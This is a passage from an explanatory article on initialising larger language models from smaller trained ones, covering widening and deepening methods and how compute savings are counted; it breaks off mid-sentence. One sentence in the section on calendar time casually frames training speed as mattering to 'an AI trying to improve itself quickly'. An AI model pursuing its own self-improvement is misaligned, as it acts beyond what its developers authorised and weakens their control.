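# Growing a larger AI model from a smaller trained one: what weight reuse saves, and whether it could replace retraining

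## What is being reused, and how is a saving measured?

Growing a neural network means building the starting weights of a larger network from the weights of a smaller, trained one. Developers of large language models rarely do this. They release models in several sizes and start most of them from random weights, even when the larger model is little more than a scaled-up version of the smaller one. Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, called this wasteful because the smaller models are expensive to train and their weights already hold knowledge that the larger model has to learn again. Research on growing networks goes back to about 1990, but Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, still describe the technique as largely absent from production training.

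The source model is the trained model that supplies the weights, and the target model is the one that starts from them. The growth factor is the target's parameter count divided by the source's. Growth is one form of warm-starting, which means starting a training run from trained weights. A from-scratch run starts from random weights. How much growth saves over a from-scratch run depends partly on the method and partly on what one counts as resource use.

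### Weights, loss and the learning rate

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Most of them are in matrices, which are grouped into layers that the input passes through one after another. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A typical matrix has roughly width times width entries, so doubling the width about quadruples the parameter count, while doubling the depth about doubles it. For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models with 80 layers each, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher is twice as wide and has 280 billion parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

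In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token, so lower is better. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly to lower it. Developers then shape the model's behaviour in post-training, using example answers and reinforcement learning. Growing a model from a smaller one saves on pretraining, and researchers usually state the saving in terms of loss, which is an imperfect measure of ability. In *EvoLM* (2025), a study of models with up to 4 billion parameters, pretraining beyond roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter did little for performance after post-training and sometimes harmed it.

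A developer can also warm-start a model without enlarging it, by continuing to pretrain it on new text. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, distinguish this continual pretraining, which typically uses billions of tokens, from instruction tuning, which uses millions or fewer.

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Many runs raise it from near zero, hold it steady for most of the training and then lower it at the end, which is called decay. Liew and Kato, for example, end at a tenth of the peak value. Decay matters for comparisons because it lowers the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the model would have reached if its schedule had ended there, and they think overlooking this partly explains earlier advice to build models too large for their data. The same mistake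 can make growth look better than it is, if a grown model that has finished its decay is compared with a from-scratch run that hasn't.

### What a training run costs

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications of numbers. (FLOP here is a count, not a speed.) For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the usual estimate is

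$$C \approx 6ND.$$

*$\mu$pscaling Small Models* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains where the six comes from. For every token, each weight takes part in two operations on the forward pass through the network, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes four more, two to find how the loss depends on the layer's input and two to find how it depends on the weight itself. The estimate leaves out some work, including the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, but it is close enough for most purposes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 80 graphics processors (GPUs) that each sustained about 382 trillion operations a second. The formula predicts 9.3 hours for this run, which took 9.9 hours.

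With a fixed budget of FLOP, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that no model could get below, since text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little training text. Minimising the sum under a fixed compute budget of $6ND$ gives the compute-optimal model. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and it hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio depends on the budget only through the gap between the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are nearly equal. Hoffmann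 and colleagues put the optimum at 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205.1 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model.

Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on a different collection of text, whereas *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann's fits, cites work in which better data lowered the optimum. The ratio also minimises only training compute. A company that expects to serve a model to many users will often train a smaller one for much longer, because each answer then costs less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such models are called overtrained, and they include many of the small models a developer could use as a source.

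If $D = 20N$, training compute becomes $120N^2$, so a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute to train. Hoffmann's estimates roughly match this, rising from $1.21 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP at 1 billion parameters to $1.23 \times 10^{22}$ at 10 billion.

### Additional compute, total compute and calendar time

Suppose a developer has a compute-optimal source with 1 billion parameters and wants a model with 2 billion. Suppose also that, after growth, the target needs only half the usual tokens to reach the loss of a from-scratch run. (That half is invented for the arithmetic.)

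| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Target from scratch | 2 billion | 40 billion | $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Target after growth | 2 billion | 20 billion | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ |

An additional-compute comparison treats the source as free. The developer spends $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP instead of $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ and saves 50%. A total-compute comparison adds the source's $1.2 \times 10^{20}$, which brings the bill to $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ and the saving down to 25%. In symbols,

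$$S_{\text{additional}} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}}, \qquad S_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{source}} + C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}},$$

where $C_{\text{after}}$ is what the grown target needs to match the final loss of the from-scratch run. Some papers give a speedup instead. A speedup of 2 is a saving of 50%.

Whether it is fair to count the source model's training compute depends on why the source was trained. Ma and colleagues leave it out of their main results, reasoning that anyone can download a trained model and grow it. They think all of it should count only when a developer trains the source solely for growth and uses it once. If the developer also sells access to the small model or grows several targets from it, only part should count. *Mixture of Training* (2026), which assembles a larger model from separately trained parts, divides similar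 shared compute among the target runs that use it. If four targets shared the source in the example, each would be assigned $0.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP of its training compute and save about 44%.

Whether growing a model saves anything can depend on whether the smaller model's training is counted. Mallik and colleagues leave it out of their main analysis, but when they included it, warm-starting a 287-million-parameter model no longer had an advantage at the two largest budgets they checked.

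Calendar time is measured separately from compute because it depends on how many chips run at once and whether the source model already exists. On the 80 GPUs used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the from-scratch target in the example would take about 4.4 hours and the grown target about 2.2. If the source already exists, the developer saves half the time, even if the same developer trained the source last year. If it doesn't, training it first adds 1.1 hours. Adding chips shortens the wait without reducing the FLOP. The same paper's 3-billion-parameter run used eight times the GPU-hours of the 1.7-billion-parameter run but took only four times as long because its cluster was twice the size.

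Wang and colleagues report that their savings in FLOP turned into similar savings in elapsed time. That is reasonable to expect when the growth step takes little compute, but it isn't guaranteed, because small models often use a chip less fully. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, each GPU sustained about 8% fewer operations per second on the smaller model. This sort of gap erased the estimated saving in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), which used small models to work out how often to repeat scarce training text, so that fewer runs would be needed at 520 million parameters. By the $6ND$ estimate, the screening and the remaining large runs together used 4.7% less compute than trying three fixed options at full size, but they took 11.1% more recorded GPU time.

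Training a frontier model takes weeks or months rather than hours, as Liew and Kato note of pretraining in general. This wait would matter more than the cost to an AI trying to improve itself quickly.

### Why the source's share of the cost is not a ceiling

Under compute-optimal training the source's share of the from-scratch cost follows directly from the square rule. For a growth factor $g$,

$$\frac{C_{\text{source}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}} = \frac{120N^2}{120(gN)^2} = \frac{1}{g^2}.$$

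Training the source takes a quarter as much compute as training the target at a growth factor of 2, and a hundredth as much at 10. These amounts do not necessarily limit what growth can save. If they did, a tenfold growth step could save at most 1%, and a comparison of total compute could never show a saving.

The conclusion assumes that a FLOP spent training a small model is as useful as one spent training a large model, but early in training it is more useful. A small model needs less compute per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute. After $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, the 2-billion-parameter run in the example has trained on 10 billion tokens, or 5 per parameter, while the 1-billion-parameter source has trained on 20 billion. By Hoffmann's estimates, 1 billion parameters is about the best size for that much compute. A curve that *Cerebras-GPT* fitted to Hoffmann's results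 puts the larger model's loss about 1% higher than the source's at this point.

The small model's lead does not last, because in the loss formula the penalty for having too few parameters stays the same however much text the model reads. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) found that in one family of models, those with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. This is a reason to do the early learning in a small network and the later learning in a large one, provided the large network keeps what the small one learned. In the worked example, training the source took $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and replaced twice as much of the target's training, $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

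In one experiment, Ma and colleagues doubled the width of a model built like OpenAI's GPT-2, training both source and target on 5 billion tokens. In units of $10^{18}$ FLOP, training the larger model from scratch took 37.9, while training the source took 10.6 and the grown model needed 6.5 more to reach the same loss. Reuse therefore saved 31.4 units on the larger model, about three times the compute used to train the source. That is a saving of 83% if the source's training isn't counted and 55% if it is, since the source took 28% as much compute as the from-scratch run.

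I would not read much into the size of these numbers, because the learning rate stayed constant throughout and so neither model had the benefit of a decay. There was also a search for good settings for the grown model, which cost another 19.7 units. Charging for both the source and the search brings the total to 36.8, nearly the price of starting from scratch. (That sum is a little hard on growth, since a single search could serve many later runs.)

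The share is still useful for checking large claims. To save half of a compute-optimal target's training at a growth factor of 10, every FLOP spent on the source would have to replace 50 in the target. This is arithmetically possible, but much harder to achieve than a ratio of two to one. Growth can also use more compute than it saves. If the target in the worked example needed more than 30 billion further tokens, a developer who had trained the source for this purpose would have used less compute by training the target from scratch.

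The square rule holds only if source and target train on the same number of tokens per parameter, so it fails when the source is overtrained and the target is not. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, which took about 95 times as much compute as training a compute-optimal model of its size. A compute-optimal model with 16 billion parameters would take only four times as much compute as that compute-optimal 8-billion-parameter model, so training Llama 3 8B took about 24 times as much compute as training the larger model from scratch would. No growth method could save total compute in this case, but a developer who downloads the weights might still save additional compute.

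## How is a wider network made from a narrower one?

Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its weights, so about three quarters of the target's starting weights have no counterpart in the source. A widening method is a rule for filling them in. Using random numbers is simple but can overwhelm what the source has learned. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *SPARKLING* that filling in the weights carelessly midway through training disturbs the size of the signals inside the network and makes the loss jump.

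Most methods instead choose the new weights so that the target gives the same output as the source for every input, which makes the growth step function-preserving. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens brought this idea into deep learning with *Net2Net* (2015), and later widening methods mostly refine their construction. Experiments from 2026 cast some doubt on whether keeping the outputs identical is worth the effort.

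### Splitting a neuron

Take a network with one input, $x$, and one hidden neuron. The neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight, 2, and applies a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The outgoing weight, 3, then multiplies the result:

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(2x).$$

To add a second neuron, Net2Net copies the first one along with its incoming weight, then divides the outgoing weight between the two:

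$$y = 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(2x) + 1.5\,\mathrm{relu}(2x).$$

An input of 1 gives an output of 6 before and after, and the two formulas agree for every other input as well.

When a real layer grows from $n$ neurons to $q$, the first $n$ keep their places and each additional neuron copies one drawn at random. Write $g(j)$ for the old neuron that neuron $j$ copies, and $c_i$ for the number of neurons that now share old neuron $i$ as their original. In this notation, the rule that *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) gives for Net2Net is

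$$W'^{\,\text{in}}_{j,k} = W^{\text{in}}_{g(j),k}, \qquad W'^{\,\text{out}}_{h,j} = \frac{W^{\text{out}}_{h,g(j)}}{c_{g(j)}}.$$

Suppose a layer grows from three neurons to five and the draw picks the second neuron for both new positions. The layer then has three copies of that neuron, including the original, each with its outgoing weights divided by three. Applying the rule to one layer after another widens the whole network.

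The difficulty comes when training resumes. Let $e$ stand for how fast the loss changes as the output changes. The gradient of an outgoing weight is $e$ times the neuron's activation (the number it passes on), and the gradient of an incoming weight is $e$ times the outgoing weight times the input. At $x = 1$ this gives:

| Starting weights | Output | Gradients of incoming weights | Gradients of outgoing weights |
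|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 6 | $3e$ | $2e$ |
| Copy, outgoing weights 1.5 and 1.5 | 6 | $1.5e$ and $1.5e$ | $2e$ and $2e$ |
| Copy, outgoing weights 1.4 and 1.6 | 6 | $1.4e$ and $1.6e$ | $2e$ and $2e$ |
| New neuron with all weights zero | 6 | $3e$ and 0 | $2e$ and 0 |

When the halves are equal, both copies receive the same gradients and updates, so they stay identical and together compute nothing that one neuron couldn't. Yu and colleagues call this a symmetry lock. Ma and colleagues prove that it can last for a whole training run. If the developer also rescales the learning rate and the other optimiser settings to suit the new width, a network widened by exact copying computes the same function as the narrow one at every step, so it uses more compute per token without learning anything extra.

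Splitting the 3 into 1.4 and 1.6 keeps the output at 6 but gives the incoming weights different gradients, so the copies diverge during training. Adding a little random noise to the copied weights also works, though it usually changes the output slightly. With an uneven split, the copies take much longer to separate under Adam, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so if one gradient is consistently 14% larger than another, the two weights still move by almost the same amount.

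### Fitting the copies into a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, whose parts depend on one another more than the layers in this example do. Each layer adds its output to a running vector that all the layers share, an arrangement called a residual connection. Net2Net lets each layer choose at random which numbers to copy, but a transformer's layers have to make the same choice. If the first layer puts the copy of its fifth number at position 600, every later layer has to do the same, or the sum will mix unrelated numbers. bert2BERT (2021) extended Net2Net to BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Wang and colleagues credit bert2BERT with this constraint, and they make the layers that add to the shared vector use one common pattern.

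Attention layers are harder to widen by duplication. Each layer contains several heads, and each head scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors, a query and a key, and adding up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into proportions. If a developer duplicates every number inside a head, each score doubles. Transformers usually divide scores by the square root of the head's size, which offsets only part of the increase, so the scores end up about 41% too large and the highest-scoring tokens get too large a share of the head's attention. Halving a later weight doesn't correct this, because softmax has already distorted the proportions.

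Mallik and colleagues avoid the problem by copying whole heads. Each copy keeps the original query, key and value weights, and only the weights in the matrix that merges the heads' results are divided by the number of copies. The alternative is to change the division in attention. Under μP, a set of rules for scaling learning rates and starting weights with width, attention divides by the head's size rather than its square root, so the doubling cancels. Ma and colleagues train under μP, and in their GPT-2 test they widened each head from 160 numbers to 320.

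Normalisation further restricts how a network can be widened, because it divides a vector by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries. For the vector (3, 4) this is 3.54, and it stays 3.54 if the whole vector is duplicated to get (3, 4, 3, 4). But copying only the second number, to get (3, 4, 4), raises it to 3.70, and padding with zeros, to get (3, 4, 0, 0), lowers it to 2.5. Either change rescales every number in the output, so partial copies and zero padding need further corrections that whole duplicates don't.

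HyperCloning, which Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, developed at Apple, is built on whole duplicates. Every vector in the target consists of complete copies of the source's vector. To double the width, each matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} W & W \\ W & W \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each output now sums two copies of every input at half weight. This preserves the source's function exactly only when the new width is a whole multiple of the old one. Mallik and colleagues used HyperCloning to go from a width of 512 to 1,280, which is 2.5 times as wide. They had to fill the last 256 columns with half a copy, and the wider network preserved the source's function only approximately.

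The equal halves in this matrix ought to cause a symmetry lock. Samragh and colleagues measured how similar the two halves of each row remained during training. The similarity started at 1 and fell in most of the layers they followed. They suspect that dropout caused the fall, because it switches off random neurons during training and so treats the two copies differently. That is compatible with the proof by Ma and colleagues, which assumes that both networks are subject to the same randomness. In the Apple tests, adding noise to the equal halves brought little benefit. Setting the off-diagonal blocks to zero and leaving $W$ whole in the other two also preserves the function, but it gave the smallest improvement of the four variants tested.

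A developer can also keep a single copy of the source and set every new weight to zero, but then the new neurons can't train, as the last row of the table shows. A new neuron's activation is zero, so its outgoing weight gets no gradient, and its outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weight gets none either. The developer can avoid this by setting only the outgoing weight to zero and making the incoming weight random. The new neuron still adds nothing to the output at first, but its outgoing weight receives a gradient and starts to grow.

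Masked Structural Growth (2024) gets a similar effect with masks, which temporarily multiply the contribution of the new parts by zero. According to its full title, it makes pretraining twice as fast. LEMON (lossless model expansion, 2024) splits weights unevenly. Yu and colleagues say it also lowers the learning rate faster after growth, on the theory that a grown model starts closer to a good solution.

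### Learning how to fill in the weights

In all these methods, a researcher fixes the rule in advance. Wang and colleagues instead learn it from data with LiGO (linear growth operator), which makes each of the larger model's weights a weighted sum of the smaller model's weights and trains the coefficients.

Without restrictions there would be far too many coefficients. Consider a source with 6 layers of width 512 and a target with 12 layers of width 768, and count just one square matrix per layer. A separate coefficient for every pair of source and target weights would make about 11 trillion. LiGO therefore widens each matrix as a block:

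$$W' = B\,W A^{\top}.$$

Each row of $B$ determines how one new output mixes the old outputs, and $A$ does the same for the inputs. Each matrix has 768 times 512 entries, so the matrices for the six source layers have about 4.7 million coefficients in total. Net2Net is a special case in which each new row or column copies a single old one. If the target model is also deeper, each of its layers starts as a learned combination of the widened layers.

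The developer trains the coefficients on the ordinary pretraining loss for 100 gradient steps, calculates the target's weights from them and then trains the target normally. Those 100 steps take a negligible share of the compute. Training the coefficients for 10,000 steps instead made the target converge only slightly faster and reduced the overall saving by about six percentage points.

Wang and colleagues compared LiGO with training from scratch and with their own rerun of bert2BERT. Samragh and colleagues compared HyperCloning with training from random starting weights. All the savings below are measured in additional compute.

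| Method | Source and target | Result to be matched | Saving over a from-scratch run |
|---|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT | BERT-Small to BERT-Base | Loss | 29.0% |
| LiGO | BERT-Small to BERT-Base | Loss | 44.7% |
| bert2BERT | DeiT-S to DeiT-B (image classifiers) | Accuracy | 40.8% |
| LiGO | DeiT-S to DeiT-B | Accuracy | 55.4% |
| LiGO | GPT2-Base (117 million parameters) to GPT2-Medium (345 million) | Loss | 22.5% |
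| HyperCloning | OPT, 350 million to 1.3 billion; Pythia, 460 million to 1.4 billion; OLMo, 1 billion to 2.9 billion | Average accuracy on ten tasks | 55% to 75% (speedups of 2.2 to 4) |

LiGO saves the least on GPT-2, the only one of the three model families listed for LiGO here that predicts the next token, as current language models do. The BERT rows involve added depth as well as width, since BERT-Small has 6 layers and BERT-Base has 12. When Wang and colleagues widened a 12-layer BERT from 512 to 768 without adding layers, LiGO saved 41.6%.

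HyperCloning's larger numbers depend heavily on its source models. The OLMo source had already trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, nearly ten times the roughly 250 billion used to train the target. By the $6ND$ estimate, training the source took about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, more than three times as much as training the target, so this pair saves no compute when the source's training is included.

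### Do the outputs have to match?

LiGO looks for weights that lower the loss and does not require the target to reproduce the source's outputs. Mallik and colleagues go further and discard function preservation deliberately. Their rule, shrink-zero-perturb, adapts a method for continuing to train a model on new data:

$$\theta_{\text{target}} = \lambda\, Z(\theta_{\text{source}}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \lambda = 0.4, \quad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{width}}}.$$

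$Z$ places each source matrix inside a larger matrix of zeros. The rule then shrinks the inherited weights to 40% of their size and adds random noise to every weight, old and new. In the one-neuron network, the shrinking alone turns $3\,\mathrm{relu}(2x)$ into $1.2\,\mathrm{relu}(0.8x)$, so the target no longer computes the source's function, and an input of 1 gives 0.96 instead of 6. In tests, the grown models still got back to the source's loss within a few steps.

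The noise gets the zero-padded neurons working. In a test that grew a model from 32 million parameters to 286 million, the final loss was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with the default amount. Noise with a standard deviation of just 0.0001 gave a loss of 2.50, so most of the benefit comes from adding any noise at all.

Shrinking helps the new neurons compete with the old ones. If $h$ is the input to a layer and $r$ is the signal that the noise sends to the new neurons, their strength relative to the old neurons is roughly

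$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lambda\,\lVert Wh + b \rVert},$$

where $b$ is the layer's bias, a constant added to its output. A $\lambda$ of 0.4 makes this ratio 2.5 times larger, which also gives the new weights larger gradients. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 generally worked best. Much less shrinking left the source's solution dominant, and much more erased what it had learned.

Mallik and colleagues compared shrink-zero-perturb with Net2Net on GPT-2-style language models of up to 610 million parameters, using the same training schedules and learning rates transferred by μP. Shrink-zero-perturb consistently reached a lower loss. By the end of training, models trained from scratch had caught up with those grown by Net2Net, but shrink-zero-perturb kept an advantage, within limits on the growth factor and token budget. It also beat HyperCloning, though the gap nearly closed. When a model was grown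 from 77 million to 287 million parameters, the loss early on was 3.14 with shrink-zero-perturb and 4.18 with HyperCloning, but at the last comparison the losses were 1.67 and 1.69. Net2Net remained competitive in short training runs on small networks without attention, an architecture that suits it better.

These results show that function preservation isn't necessary, but not that it does harm, because Net2Net and HyperCloning also start from duplicated neurons, and the duplication could be the cause. Yu and colleagues separated the two possibilities. They used OLMoE, a mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its weights for each token), and doubled the inner width of its experts halfway through a run of 200 billion tokens. At first, exact copying gave the worst final loss of the ways they tried to fill the new weights, once they had corrected the scale of the signals.

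Yu and colleagues then changed only the optimiser's state. AdamW, the variant of Adam they used, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares. When the copies were given the same averages as the originals, both kept changing in the same way, and the same happened when the averages were cleared for every weight. When only the copies' averages were cleared, the model recovered faster and finished with a lower loss. They also raised the learning rate for the new weights alone, over 250 steps, to a peak of 1.3 times its current value. With both changes, exact copying became the best starting point they tested, which showed that the problem had been the copies changing in step with the originals, rather than the wider model starting with the same outputs as the narrower one.

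The size of the jump in loss just after growth also did not predict the final loss. Yu and colleagues argue that preserving the root mean square of the signals in each layer matters more than preserving the output. For five ways of filling the new weights, scaling them to preserve this quantity led to a larger initial jump but a lower final loss than leaving them unscaled.

Their full method used 20% to 35% less compute than training the wider model from scratch for the same 200 billion tokens, with the small model's share counted. The percentages themselves follow from the schedule. When half the tokens go to a model with $N_s$ active parameters and half to one with $N_t$, the saving is

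$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{N_s}{N_t}\right),$$

or 35% when 450 million active parameters become 1.5 billion. What the experiment tests is how much quality this costs. In that case the final loss was 2.2415, against 2.2225 from scratch and 2.2615 for ordinary function-preserving copying, so the new method removed about half of the gap. It scored 1.7 points higher than the from-scratch model on average across twelve tests, but more than half of that lead came from a single arithmetic test. The better evidence is a separate comparison at equal total compute, in which the grown models reached a lower loss than the from-scratch ones.

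Ma and colleagues add noise so that the copies don't stay identical, and they also copy the optimiser's state, suitably rescaled. The noise shrinks with width in the same way as ordinary random starting weights, so that it neither vanishes nor dominates in a very wide network. They also halve the learning rate of the hidden matrices when they double the width under Adam. Each copied weight is half its old size, but at the old learning rate Adam would still move it by a full-sized step, and the two copies' changes would add up to twice the intended change in the output.

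Their theory lets them choose the noise level on a small model and use it on a large one. For GPT-2, they searched for settings while widening heads from 16 numbers to 32, so each trial took about 1/48 of the compute needed at full size. A best noise level of zero would have meant that widening was no better than training the source for longer. In every experiment, the best level they found was above zero, even though the noise pushed the starting loss above the source's final loss. The gains did not always extend to new data. A widened image classifier had a lower training loss than the from-scratch model but did worse on validation images.

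The comparison by Mallik and colleagues does not show whether shrink-zero-perturb would beat these newer forms of copying, because they started every grown model with a fresh optimiser. They wanted a method that works when a developer has only the published weights. The methods of Yu and Ma also need the optimiser's state, which a company growing its own model could save but someone downloading a model often could not get.

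## How is a deeper network made from a shallower one?

New layers have the same shape as old ones, so a developer can add depth without changing any existing matrix. Each new layer can start as a copy of a trained one. The developer has to choose where the new layers go and whether they should initially pass their input through unchanged.

### Copied layers and identity blocks

Suppose a trained model has four layers, numbered 1 to 4, and a developer wants eight.

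| Method | Order of the layers | New layers start as | Function-preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 | Copies | No |
| Interposition | 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 | Copies | No |
| Identity blocks | 1 I 2 I 3 I 4 I | Blocks (I) that pass their input on unchanged | Yes |

Copying changes the outputs because each layer computes a contribution $f(x)$ and adds it to the running vector $x$. A copy placed straight after the original adds a second contribution:

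$$x + f(x) + f\big(x + f(x)\big).$$

If the layer adds a tenth of whatever it receives, running it twice turns an input of 100 into 121 instead of 110. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, found that current transformers lose only a little accuracy right after growth. They attribute this to the position of the normalisation step, which now acts on each layer's input and leaves the running vector unchanged. BERT normalises the running vector itself after every addition, so they expect a much larger drop there.

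An identity block avoids the drop because it adds zero to its input, which leaves the model's output unchanged. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) inserts one after each old layer and sets the scale and bias of its normalisation steps to zero, so the rest of the block receives only zeros. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) instead copies an existing layer and sets the copy's last matrix to zero.

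Zeroing a block's normalisation and zeroing its last matrix both preserve the source's outputs, but the second trains better. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, found that blocks with zeroed normalisation learned poorly, while blocks with a zeroed last matrix converged as fast as plain copies, without the jump in loss that copying causes. Zeroed normalisation probably learns poorly for the same reason that all-zero neurons don't train in a widened network. It leaves every matrix in the block without a gradient until the scale and bias have moved. A zeroed last matrix still receives ordinary activations, so it starts learning at once.

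### Stacking against interposition

Linyuan Gong and colleagues introduced stacking in 2019 to speed up the training of BERT. According to Shen and colleagues, Gong's team trained 3 layers for 50,000 steps, stacked them to make 6 and trained those for 70,000 more, then stacked again and trained all 12 for 280,000. Measured as layers times steps, this is 18% less work than training 12 layers for all 400,000 steps. Gong's team also found that stacking no longer saved compute if it came after a certain number of steps.

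Stacking became the usual choice, and a 2024 study by Du and colleagues also favoured it. But most of this work grew models that had been trained only briefly. Wang, Ding and colleagues suspected that the order of the copied layers matters more once the layers have taken on different roles.

The source model in this test was a mixture of experts with 20 layers and about 3 billion parameters, 700 million of them active for each token. Doubling the layers gave a 6-billion-parameter model with 1 billion active. Saved copies from different points in the source's training were each grown by both methods, then trained for the same number of further steps. The two methods performed alike on copies trained with up to about $5.9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, the compute-optimal amount for 700 million active parameters. On copies trained for longer, interposition gave the better model.

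Wang, Ding and colleagues base their explanation on the size of the weights. At the start of training, every layer's weights have the same typical size. At about 1.2 times the compute-optimal amount of training, a lasting pattern appeared in which the weights get larger from layer to layer. In the fully trained source, the root mean square of the expert weights rose from 0.0323 in the first layer to 0.0356 in the last. Stacking puts a first layer directly after a last one, so this figure drops by 9% between them, about ten times the average difference between neighbouring layers. Interposition repeats each value next to the original, so the rise stays smooth. After 16,000 further training steps, the stacked model had closed about four fifths of the gap, and the researchers think it used up training in doing so.

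This doesn't show that the break causes the worse result. The weight sizes could just be a sign that layers have specialised by position. Stacking feeds the output of layer 4 into layer 1, which has only processed vectors that come directly from the input. That could worsen the result whatever the size of the weights.

Interposition kept its advantage when the model grew from 20 layers to 80, and again on a 17-billion-parameter model that had used 13 times its compute-optimal amount. But Bu found the two methods almost indistinguishable when growing a six-layer GPT-2. The batch size in that study implies that the source had already trained on at least 16 billion tokens, well over a hundred per parameter, so interposition should have won clearly according to the threshold from the mixture-of-experts tests. Perhaps six layers are too few to take on such different roles, or the result depends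 on the optimiser, since Bu mainly used a newer one called Muon. Interposition still looks like the safer choice for a well-trained source with many layers.

### Starting with almost no layers

Bu's main proposal is to do most of the training before the model has any real depth. A model with no transformer layers has only a table that turns tokens into vectors and a matrix that turns vectors into predictions, so it can do little more than guess the next token from the current one. Bu trains such a model, or one with a single layer, for 80% of the run's steps. All the remaining layers then go in at once, either with random weights or as copies of the single layer, and the full-sized model trains for the last 20%. If the source has $N_s$ parameters and the target $N_t$, the cost relative to a from-scratch run with the same number of steps is

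$$0.8\,\frac{N_s}{N_t} + 0.2.$$

The largest test grew a GPT-2-style model from 150 million parameters to 7 billion, with 60 layers. The formula gives a total-compute saving of 78%, including the compute used to train the source model, which is close to the 80% that Bu claims. For a smaller test, from 39 million parameters to 124 million, the formula gives only 55% because the token table makes up almost a third of the grown model. The final loss was within 0.2% of the from-scratch run for the large model and within 0.5% for the small one.

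Right after the expansion, the loss jumps so high that the earlier training seems wasted. It then falls quickly until it matches the loss of the from-scratch run. In one set of runs, a model grown from 1 layer to 12 took about 16 billion tokens to catch up, whether it was grown 10% or 60% of the way through training. To check that the early training helped, Bu also trained the large model from scratch for only as many steps as the grown model had at full size. This shorter run finished with a clearly higher loss than the grown model.

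The method depends on the learning-rate schedule. Bu uses the common warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises over the first 2% of the run, stays constant, then decays over the last 10%, so the new layers get substantial training at the full rate. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along a curve for most of the run. GPT-2 models could no longer catch up if the growth came after about halfway through a run with a cosine schedule, compared with about 80% of the way through with warmup-stable-decay.

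The choice of runs may inflate the 80% figure. All the language models were trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of about 9 billion tokens. The step counts and batch sizes imply that the 124-million-parameter model trained on about 315 billion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, which is about 35 passes through the same text. Long stretches of such a run barely lower the loss, so using a tiny model for them does little harm to the final result. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on too few tokens, about 39 billion, or fewer than 6 per parameter. A series of smaller models is more informative, with 50 tokens per parameter for those built like Llama 3 and 100 for those built like DeepSeek-V3. Bu reports that growing these models was 3 to 5 times as compute-efficient as training them at full size. The largest had 2 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the method works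 for a much larger model trained on trillions of fresh tokens.

Bu also found that a six-layer source did no better than a one-layer source when both were grown at the same point, about 60% of the way through training. What the extra layers had learned hardly mattered given enough training afterwards. The method therefore saves compute when training a new model, but we learn little from it about how to benefit from an existing model that took a lot of compute to train.

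### What has to carry over besides the weights

A run that stops and resumes at the same size normally restores more than the weights. It also needs the optimiser's running averages and its place in the learning-rate schedule. Shen and colleagues argue that growth should carry over all three. Under Adam, each weight moves by

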